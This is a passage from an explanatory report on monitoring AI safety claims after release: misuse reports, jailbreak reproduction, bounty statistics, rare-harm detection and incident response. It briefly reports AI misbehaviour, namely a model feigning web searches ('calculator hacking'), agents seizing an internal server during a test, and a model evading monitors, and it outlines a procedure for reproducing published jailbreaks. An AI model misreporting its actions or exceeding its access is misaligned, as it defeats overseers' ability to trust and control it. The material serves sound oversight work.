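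The cases also include only misuse that someone detected. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Groups that want to stay hidden may prefer an open-weight model. Many groups also combine tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described actors who had used, or tried to use, another American company's model as well as OpenAI's. Each company then sees only part of the operation and may judge its own contribution harmless.

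Finally, the developer is judging its own safeguards. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, using only the company's weakest models. Anthropic regards that use of weak models as evidence that the filters on its stronger ones work, and it rates the help the researcher got as mostly clerical. Both conclusions are plausible, and the first fits another case, in which employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But outsiders cannot see the bird flu conversations, and the researcher may have had other reasons for using a weak model.

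A developer's admissions against its own interest deserve more weight. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in a set of Chinese surveillance cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

### Missing technical detail

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with their reports. These traces, such as network addresses and file names, let other organizations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Anthropic's November 2025 report had none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them defenders could not tell whether they were also victims. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher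 Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the public. He gave CyberScoop no further reason. Anthropic's 2026 report lists indicators for several operations, so its practice has changed. In the biology cases, the company still does not name the institutions, countries, techniques or most of the biological agents. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not assert that they intended harm, and that identifying them could expose them to harm. This is a good reason to leave out names, but the omissions make the cases almost impossible to check.

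Someone maintaining a safety argument needs different details than a network defender does. The most useful would be the model version, the safeguards that were running, the dates of first use and detection, and the share of harmful requests that got through. A company could publish most of these without helping attackers. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, asked for some similar information about the espionage campaign, including how often humans had to intervene and where the model failed.

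### Whether a case has changed a developer's risk assessment

Developers usually say they respond to misuse by improving their defenses. OpenAI wrote in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defenses. Such refinements may be no more than patches. Anthropic did raise risk ratings in 2026, but after failures of its own rather than misuse by customers.

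The biology section of Anthropic's 2026 report gives the clearest case of customer misuse changing a developer's view. Two researchers used Claude in work on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. The filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect a user's intent in such work. It now believes it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programs for trusted users.

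That is a substantial change, because the safety argument would then have to show that the company can identify trustworthy users as well as dangerous requests. But Anthropic did not give a new risk estimate with this conclusion or identify a claim in an existing safety argument that it no longer believed.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, updated an analysis from that January. It reported that attackers no longer used AI only to work faster, and had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running. Other developers could reasonably treat this finding as an external trigger, especially if they had argued that AI gave attackers little new ability. But it is an assessment of the threat, and Google could hold it without changing its opinion of Gemini's safeguards.

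### How to assess a published attack

A published attack is easier to evaluate than a misuse case because staff can try it themselves. The invented company could take these steps, with access to the results restricted to the few people who need them:

1. Reproduce the attack on the current system. Staff try the standard set of 20 harmful requests in the company's own app and through every other form of access, since some customers use older versions. An expert checks the answers, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give useless advice. If all 20 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so staff should ask the attack's author which version and settings were used.
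2. Find out how widely it works. An attack that succeeds on one topic casts doubt on the evidence for that topic. One that succeeds on every topic is a universal jailbreak, and the whole of claim 1 loses its support.
3. Estimate the skill and cost required. The inventor may have needed weeks, but the risk depends mostly on what it costs someone to copy the method. The company can give the published description to an employee with no relevant experience and time the attempt.
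4. Search past logs for earlier use, as far back as they go. Any use before publication means that somebody else already had the method and the monitors missed it.
5. Update each affected claim and record the results, including failed attempts to reproduce the attack. If the attack fails now but worked on last month's version, the claim was still wrong last month.

Suppose the company applies this to the forum post in the earlier table of six events. Staff reproduce 19 of the 20 answers, the method works on all five topics they try, and an inexperienced employee needs 40 minutes. In the logs, they find four accounts that used the method before the post appeared, the first of them 16 days earlier. That is more than twice as long as claim 2 allows, so the claim is false. Without the search, staff could have fixed the filter within a week of the post and recorded a success. (Whether fast repair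 can itself support a safety argument is a separate question.)

### Public challenges and bounties

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. Unlike threat reports, these programs provide a measure of how much effort went into the attempts.

Anthropic first ran a private bounty program in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In its public challenge of February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make Claude answer eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded on all eight, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of further testing against newer filters had produced no universal jailbreak.

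The two clean results are weaker evidence than they appear. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is $e^{-3000/3700}$, or 44 percent. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is 63 percent, so the later result would be likely even if the newer filters were no better than the old ones. To claim with 95 percent confidence that universal jailbreaks take longer than 3,700 hours to find on average, a company would need about 11,000 hours of testing without finding one.

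The calculation assumes that all testers are equally skilled and that they report what they find. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak might keep or sell it instead if the prize is small.

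## Detect a rising rate of rare harmful outputs

Complaints revealed that the invented company's assistant had encouraged self-harm in nine conversations. Staff now want to know how often this happens and whether it is becoming more common. Suppose they read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no cases. At two minutes per conversation, the reading would take one person about two years.

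Finding none does not mean that the rate is zero. If a share $p$ of all conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100,000 conversations the bound is about 3 in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that allows 300 harmful ones every day.

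Reading randomly chosen conversations is impractical for detecting much rarer harmful answers. Claim 1 allows about 3.5 harmful answers a week in 70 million conversations. To show that the true rate was no higher, staff would have to read about 60 million conversations without finding any harmful answers.

### Finding the real cases among the false alarms

Automated monitors can scan every conversation, but they make mistakes. Suppose the assistant encourages self-harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, or 100 a day, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. Each day it flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

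A graph of daily flags would therefore show almost nothing about harm. If the harmful conversations doubled, the total would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180, but chance alone moves it by about 100 from one day to the next.

A slower, more careful monitor can check the flags. If it also catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 181 remain, 81 of them harmful. One person can read those in a day. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they come from the same supplier. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues similarly used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a larger one to classify the rest. When they checked the screening, it had kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations.

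If there are too many flags to read, staff can read a random sample and scale up the count. Reading 1,000 of the original 10,090 flags would turn up about nine harmful conversations. Because that count is so small, the estimate for all the flags would range from roughly 40 to 170 harmful conversations a day.

Staff learn much less from a random sample of the conversations that the monitor passed. If they read 1,000 of the nearly 10 million and find nothing, there could still be 30,000 missed cases a day. Stratified sampling is more efficient. Staff read a larger share of the groups where harm is more likely, such as conversations that scored just below the monitor's threshold, and weight the results accordingly. If they read one in 50 conversations in a group, each case they find there counts as 50.

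### When better detection looks like more harm

If engineers raise the monitor's catch rate from 60 to 90 percent, confirmed cases rise by half even though the assistant behaves as before. Someone who sees only a graph of confirmed cases will conclude that the newest model is worse.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The press interpreted this as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, Bloomberg discovered about six months later that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports after scanning its model training data. None of these concerned AI-generated material, but the reporting form had a single checkbox for anything to do with generative AI, so it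 didn't separate the two. Amazon had also set its scanner to be over-inclusive, so many of the matches were probably false.

The figures for the full year have the same problem. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.5 million AI-related reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained no actionable information. Just over 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. A change in the law can also raise the number of reports. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law expanded their duty to report. NCMEC regards the higher figure as closer to the truth, which means the earlier one was far too low.

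Better recording of harms can even make the safer of two products look more harmful. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that analyzes the medical records of several health plans. When researchers tested its methods on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier studies suggested the opposite. The newer vaccine probably looked worse because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

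The invented company should run its old and new monitors side by side for several weeks and keep using the old count until the new one has a baseline. Staff can also run the new monitor on past conversations if the logs still exist. They should mark every change to the monitors, the reviewers' instructions and the model on the graph. Reviewers can change their standards without noticing, so it helps to slip some already-judged conversations into each week's batch.

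### Deciding whether one week's count is too high

Even if detection stays the same, the number of confirmed cases varies by chance. When cases occur independently at a steady average of $\lambda$ a week, the chance of $c$ or more in one week comes from the Poisson distribution:

$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The company used this formula, with $\lambda$ at 3.5, to set its triggers for claim 1. Suppose growth in use has since raised the expected number of cases to four a week. The chance of nine or more cases in a week is then 2.1 percent, so a weekly check at that threshold gives about one false alarm a year. If the rate doubles to eight, the chance of nine or more rises to 41 percent, and the check takes about two and a half weeks on average to raise an alarm.

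Staff should count each case in the week the conversation took place, even if they confirm it later. Otherwise, a reviewer who clears a backlog will create a false spike.

A single-week threshold does not use counts from earlier weeks. Weekly counts of 7, 8, 7 and 8 would not trigger it, although 30 cases in four weeks is nearly twice the expected 16.

### Adding up the excess

In the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, staff keep a running total. Each week, they add the new count of harmful outputs and subtract a reference value $k$. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero so that a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later rise. When the total exceeds a limit $h$, they investigate.

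To detect a rise from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$, the standard reference value is

$$k = \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}$$

For a rise from four cases a week to eight, $k = 4/\ln 2 \approx 5.77$. Suppose the limit is 10 and the next five counts are 5, 7, 9, 8 and 10.

| Week | Confirmed cases | Cases minus 5.77 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
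| 3 | 9 | 3.23 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.23 | 6.69 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.23 | 10.92 |

The total passes the limit in week five. The simple threshold of nine would have raised the alarm in week three, but it also gives a false alarm every year. The limit on the total would give false alarms less than once in 20 years on average. A company that watches only one kind of harm would probably choose a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

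Staff set the limit $h$ by simulation. They decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, generate thousands of series of random counts averaging four a week, and adjust $h$ until the average time to a false alarm matches their choice.

The method is slow to detect rises smaller than the one it is designed for. If the rate went from four to six, this version would typically take several months to signal. Staff can run several totals at once, each with a reference value for a different size of rise, as *Multichart Schemes for Detecting Changes in Disease Incidence* does.

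All this assumes that the company knows the normal rate. Suppose it recorded 40 cases in ten weeks. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.4 a week. If it is 5.4, a threshold of nine gives five false alarms a year instead of the one that staff expect.

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, studied this problem for disease surveillance. Earlier advice was to collect at least 200 periods of baseline data, which takes almost four years for weekly counts, and even that can be too few for very rare events. If the baseline contains no cases, the standard calculation sets the limit at zero, and any single case raises an alarm. They raise the limit enough to allow for uncertainty about the normal rate, drawing on what experts already know about it. On records of returning travelers with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne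 disease, this method detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A higher limit slows detection, and an AI company that replaces its model every few months will often have to accept that delay.

### Sequential tests from vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers also have to check new data every week without constantly raising false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, applied separately to 52 weekly counts, would give at least one false alarm in 93 percent of years. A sequential test instead fixes the chance of a false alarm for the whole period, perhaps at 5 percent, and divides it among the weekly checks.

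The Vaccine Safety Datalink first used a test that compares two hypotheses, that the risk is normal and that it is $R$ times normal. With $c$ cases observed and $\mu$ expected, the evidence for the higher risk is the log-likelihood ratio

$$c\ln R - \mu(R-1)$$

A positive value favors the higher risk, and a negative value favors the normal risk. Davis recalls that the test gave opposite results for one new childhood vaccine, depending on whether the researchers looked for a 20 percent increase in risk or a doubling.

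For example, suppose a team sees 120 cases when it expected 100. With $R = 1.2$ the result is about 1.9, which favors a raised risk. With $R = 2$ it is about −17, which strongly favors normal risk. Both results are correct, since 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200, but a team that tested only for a doubling would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by letting the data choose $R$. His maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever value above 1 fits best, which is $c/\mu$ when there are more cases than expected:

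$$c\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu)$$

In the five weeks in the table, the invented company had 39 cases against 20 expected. The formula gives 7.0, so the counts are over 1,100 times as likely at a rate of 7.8 a week as at a rate of four. If those five weeks had followed 50 weeks with exactly four cases each, the totals would be 239 against 220, and the formula would give only 0.8. This test is therefore best for the first months after a release, when every week of data comes from the new model. Cumulative sums are better for a product that has run normally for a long time.

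The Datalink adopted the new test and used it to monitor several vaccines. It found that children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox were twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. After further analyses confirmed this, the US health authorities recommended separate injections for the first dose in most young children. The further analyses were necessary because a quick comparison may not account for other differences between the groups.

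Reviewers sometimes change their minds about cases they have already counted. Silva and Maro (2026) give an example in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* where a third of adverse events would fall in the four weeks after vaccination by chance. If all four events so far fall in those weeks, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 percent, which is low enough for an alarm. If reviewers later decide that one of the four fell outside those weeks, the probability of three or more is 11 percent, and the alarm was not justified. Silva and Maro propose setting stricter limits from the start, based on how many cases might later change. An AI company can estimate that number by having a second expert re-examine a sample of its confirmed cases.

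### Watching many harms at once

A company has to watch for more than one kind of harm. The US study *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* tracked 15 health outcomes in children every month and described its method as rapid screening. If each of 15 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal is 54 percent.

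Suppose the invented company tracks 20 harms and expects four cases of each per week. An alarm threshold of nine cases a week for each harm would produce about 22 false alarms a year. To cut that to about one, staff would have to raise the threshold to 12. If one of the harms then doubled in frequency, its weekly count would take nine weeks on average to reach the threshold.

A strict cumulative sum is useful here. Twenty running totals, each with a limit of 10, would also produce at most about one false alarm a year in total, but would detect a doubling of the rate in about five weeks. The company can set a lower limit for help with weapons and a higher one for rude answers, as long as it chooses the limits before it sees the counts.

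### Changes in use and clusters of attacks

A count can rise because more people use the product. If traffic grows by half, the expected number rises from four to six, and eight cases in a week are unremarkable. Staff should recalculate the expected number and the reference value from each week's traffic.

The rate of harmful outputs also depends on what people use the model for. Sharma and colleagues rated how far conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Suppose the rates are 8 and 0.5 percent, and relationship conversations grow from a tenth to a fifth of the total, with software conversations making up the rest. The overall rate would rise from 1.25 to 2 percent even though the model had not changed.

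Such risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. The rise was clearest after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Hospitals have a similar difficulty, since a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes risk-adjusted cumulative sums, which weight each outcome by the patient's risk before surgery. In a version that looks for a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2 percent risk adds 0.67 to the total. The death of a patient with a 40 percent risk adds only 0.36, and that patient's survival subtracts 0.34. A chat company could adjust for risk in the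 same way, using topic, country or type of account. Keeping a separate count for each main topic is simpler, but each count will be smaller and take longer to reveal a rise.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during that time, which may explain some of the variation. A baseline from the first week after release could therefore soon be out of date.

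Attackers violate the assumption that cases occur independently, because one person may retry a successful method a dozen times and others copy it. Suppose harmful answers still average four a week but always come in groups of three. The chance of nine or more in a week then rises from 2 to 15 percent, so an alarm set at nine would go off falsely about eight times a year.

Staff can reduce this problem by counting accounts or separate incidents as well as answers. But they should not dismiss a cluster as noise, because ten accounts that use the same unusual wording may all have found the same jailbreak. Such a cluster should fire an event trigger at once, whatever the weekly total. Attackers can change their methods when the safeguards change, so a low rate last month is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than about accidental failures.

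### OpenAI's published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave some of the first public estimates from a large AI company of how often rare kinds of conversations occur.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes suicidal thoughts and indirect signs) |
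| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. These figures describe the users' condition, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the subject, but did not publish the rate before or after. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent of such conversations to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

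OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable. It also acknowledged that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will produce false alarms. The announcement gives no error rates or uncertainty intervals, and the error could be large. If a detector flags 0.07 percent of users and misses nobody, the true figure is about 0.04 percent if it wrongly flags 0.03 percent of healthy users, but about 0.01 percent if it wrongly flags 0.06 percent of them.

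People who check the detector do not always agree with one another. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable agreed in 71 to 77 percent of cases.

Sharma and colleagues found that 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, with a 95 percent interval of 0.045 to 0.052. That interval accounts only for sampling error. It would be just as narrow if the classifier missed half of the cases, and the researchers regard the figure as a probable lower bound. A company that publishes a rate should report the uncertainty from both sampling and classifier error, and keep its definition of the harm fixed if it wants people to compare the rate from year to year.

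### Forecasting rare behavior before release

Developers would prefer to know the rate before release. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses in one test may still have a small chance $p$ of drawing a harmful answer. Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest $p$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest $p$ grows predictably with the number of questions.

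Suppose the riskiest of 100 test questions draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If $p$ is the probability that the riskiest question draws a harmful answer, $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. For 100,000 questions it would be 3.9, so the riskiest question would draw a harmful answer about 2 percent of the time.

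In tests on misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Developers could use such forecasts to recognize that a clean test is misleading, but the forecasts are far too rough to detect a doubling of the risk. The researchers also assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions and that attackers would not adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast with recent conversations while the model is in use, which would help account for changes in its users.

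Measuring such small probabilities normally takes a huge number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling from a version of the model made more likely to give harmful answers, then correcting for the difference. The paper also showed that asking each question only once can miss most of the questions that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when asked once, but did so at least once for 74 percent of them over 10,000 tries per question.

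In OpenAI's method, described by Williams and colleagues, researchers take the openings of real conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next answer in each, and count the failures. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4 and then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

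The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error probably came from differences between the simulation and the real product. A company that used such a forecast as its baseline would see an apparent 21-fold rise on the first day. It is safer to use the forecast to decide what to watch for, and to take the baseline from confirmed cases after release.

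Like other pre-release tests, the method can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. But old conversations may not contain the situations that matter if the new model has abilities or tools its predecessor lacked.

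## Act while the evidence is still ambiguous

Staff using a cumulative sum can take five weeks to detect that the rate of a harm has doubled. They often have to decide much sooner, when they have a single report and several possible explanations for it. Suppose a business customer sends the invented company a screenshot in which the assistant gives complete instructions for making a toxin. The customer keeps no records, so staff cannot check the conversation. Someone may have found a new jailbreak, or the user may have edited the screenshot or taken it from another company's product. The instructions also may not work. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) lists similar possibilities for a model that seems to have invented a cyberattack and evaded its monitors: the model may have repeated its training data, the attack may fail outside the test environment, or the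 logs may be faulty.

As far as anyone knows, the instructions have led to no harm. This is weak evidence about the safeguards, though some managers will take it as proof that they are good enough and others will call it luck. If only one in 20 such answers leads to harm, a harmless outcome is 95 percent as likely when the safeguards are broken as when they work.

### Normalization of deviance and hindsight

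People can get used to warning signs that keep turning out to be harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, and her best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. Inspectors first found damage after the shuttle program's second flight, in November 1981. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, reacted to further damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why each step seemed reasonable at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred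 in circumstances that seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the rocket was working as predicted.

NASA treated each safe shuttle return as a reason to lower its standards, which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared to Russian roulette. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a disaster before Challenger was lost. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe missions in a row.

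Vaughan disagreed with Feynman. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, because engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced the staff that it was safe to fly. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and the O-rings stand out mainly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened.

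It is fairer to judge people by what they could have worked out from the information they had, but NASA and Thiokol still did badly by that standard. On the night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage, but they left out the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights with O-ring temperatures of 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, three had damage, while all four flights at 63 degrees or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

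### A rule for deciding when to restrict

Suppose the invented company's staff were 99 percent sure of claim 1 before the screenshot arrived. They judge that they would be ten times likelier to receive such a screenshot if the claim were false than if it were true. They multiply the odds that the claim is false by ten and convert the result back to a probability $p$:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 10 \approx 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{0.10}{1.10} \approx 9\%$$

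An inquiry will take two weeks. If claim 1 is false and the assistant stays unrestricted during that time, the resulting harm will be 100 units. Blocking all questions about toxins would prevent the harm, but it would lose 5 units of use whether or not the claim is false. The probability that claim 1 is false is 0.09, so the expected harm with no restriction is $0.09 \times 100 = 9$ units. That is more than the 5 units lost by blocking, so the company should block the questions, even though claim 1 is probably true.

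In general, restriction is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the restriction and $L$ the loss it would prevent if the claim were false. Here the threshold is 5 percent. Such arithmetic does not guarantee a cautious decision: the FAA estimated the risk of further accidents after the first 737 MAX crash and let the aircraft keep flying.

The inputs are guesses, so staff should check how much the inputs can change before the answer changes. The table shows the chance that claim 1 is false, given the screenshot.

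| Chance before the screenshot | Screenshot 5 times likelier if the claim is false | 10 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| 2% | 9.3% | 16.9% | 29.0% |

Halving either original guess lowers the result to just below 5 percent. When plausible guesses lead to different answers, staff should look for evidence they can get quickly. A second screenshot from an unconnected user would raise the chance to about 50 percent if it were equally strong evidence, but a copy of the first would add nothing.

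Staff could also spend half a day trying the same questions on the assistant. If harm builds up evenly over the two weeks, leaving the assistant unrestricted for that half-day adds about 0.3 units of expected harm. Waiting for the result makes sense if most of the 5-unit loss from restriction happens only once, such as when customers' software breaks. If that loss also builds up evenly, restricting the assistant for half a day loses less than 0.2 units, so the company should restrict first and lift the restriction if the test is reassuring.

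When the loss is uncertain, staff should use the average loss, which can be much higher than the most likely one. If the loss has a 90 percent chance of being 100 units and a 10 percent chance of being 1,000, the average is 190 and the threshold falls to 2.6 percent.

The rule is weakest for catastrophic harm. If the loss would be a million units, the threshold for the chance that claim 1 is false is 1 in 200,000, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. Before the screenshot, staff already accepted a 1 percent chance, which is 2,000 times the threshold, so the rule would have required a restriction from the first day. Averages are also a poor guide when nobody can recover from the loss. A trigger written in advance suits such harms better.

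OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind, which the company adopted for training and testing its most capable models. When monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is false. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but pausing a training run disrupts customers much less than switching off a product they use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's system paused the work automatically if a research model reached the internet.

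### Interim measures

Lighter measures make sense at lower probabilities. Suppose the company could limit access at a cost of 1 unit and prevent half of the harm. The expected cost would be $1 + 50p$, compared with $100p$ for doing nothing and 5 for blocking questions about toxins. Limiting access then has the lowest expected cost whenever $p$ is between 2 and 8 percent. If the screenshot had raised the chance to only 4 percent, limiting access would have been better than either blocking the questions or doing nothing.

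*Deployment Corrections* (2023) describes measures ranging from limits on individual users to removing a model from the market, and recommends giving the whole process one clear owner. The table applies that range to the assistant, using invented owners and time limits.

| Measure | Use for the assistant | Main drawback | Owner | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | Keep API records for 90 days instead of 30. | It prevents no harm by itself. | Head of monitoring | 30 days |
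| Limited access | Cap the number of questions from new accounts. | Attackers can open more accounts. | Head of safety | 14 days |
| Disabled feature | Stop answering questions about toxins. | Doctors and students lose useful answers. | Executive on call | 14 days |
| Pause | Switch the assistant off, except for emergency services. | Customers' own products stop working. | Chief executive | 3 days |
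| Withdrawal | Remove this version and go back to an older one. | The older version may have the same fault. | Chief executive | 30 days |

On the expiry date, the owner has to lift, extend or strengthen the measure and record her reasons. If she misses the date, the measure stays in force and the decision passes to her superior. Without a date, a measure can continue for months because nobody reviews it.

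When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it set a condition for resuming. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A condition prevents staff from lifting a restriction just because time has passed, but this one did not specify who had to be confident or on what evidence. The pause lasted eleven days. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had resumed its research workloads one at a time as each met new security requirements, a condition that is easier to check.

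The heavier measures become harder to use as a product spreads. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself endanger lives. The developer should therefore agree in advance which customers will keep their access and what the others will use instead. A promise to do this later is not enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's incident procedures at 50 percent, partly because the policy said the company "will develop" them.

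### Preserve the evidence before changing anything

A restriction or repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If engineers overwrite the filter without saving a copy, nobody can later test whether the old version would have allowed the answer in the screenshot. Xiyue's proposal therefore devotes the first six hours to preserving evidence. Staff secure the logs, record which versions of the model and tests were running, restrict access to the records, and save the full sequence of prompts and answers.

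*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists additional evidence to save after an incident involving an agent: the agent's memory, the documents it retrieved and a snapshot of the isolated environment in which it ran. It recommends tamper-evident logs and a record of each decision. The invented company would also have to suspend its policy of deleting records after 30 days.

If harm is continuing, staff can't spend hours copying evidence before they act. They should choose measures that stop the activity without erasing anything, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal server during a test. That day, the company took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

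Investigators also need to preserve competing explanations, because otherwise the first plausible one can become the official one. Xiyue wants the first written account to separate observations from inferences, rank the explanations, say what evidence is missing and record any disagreement among the investigators.

### Who has to prove what

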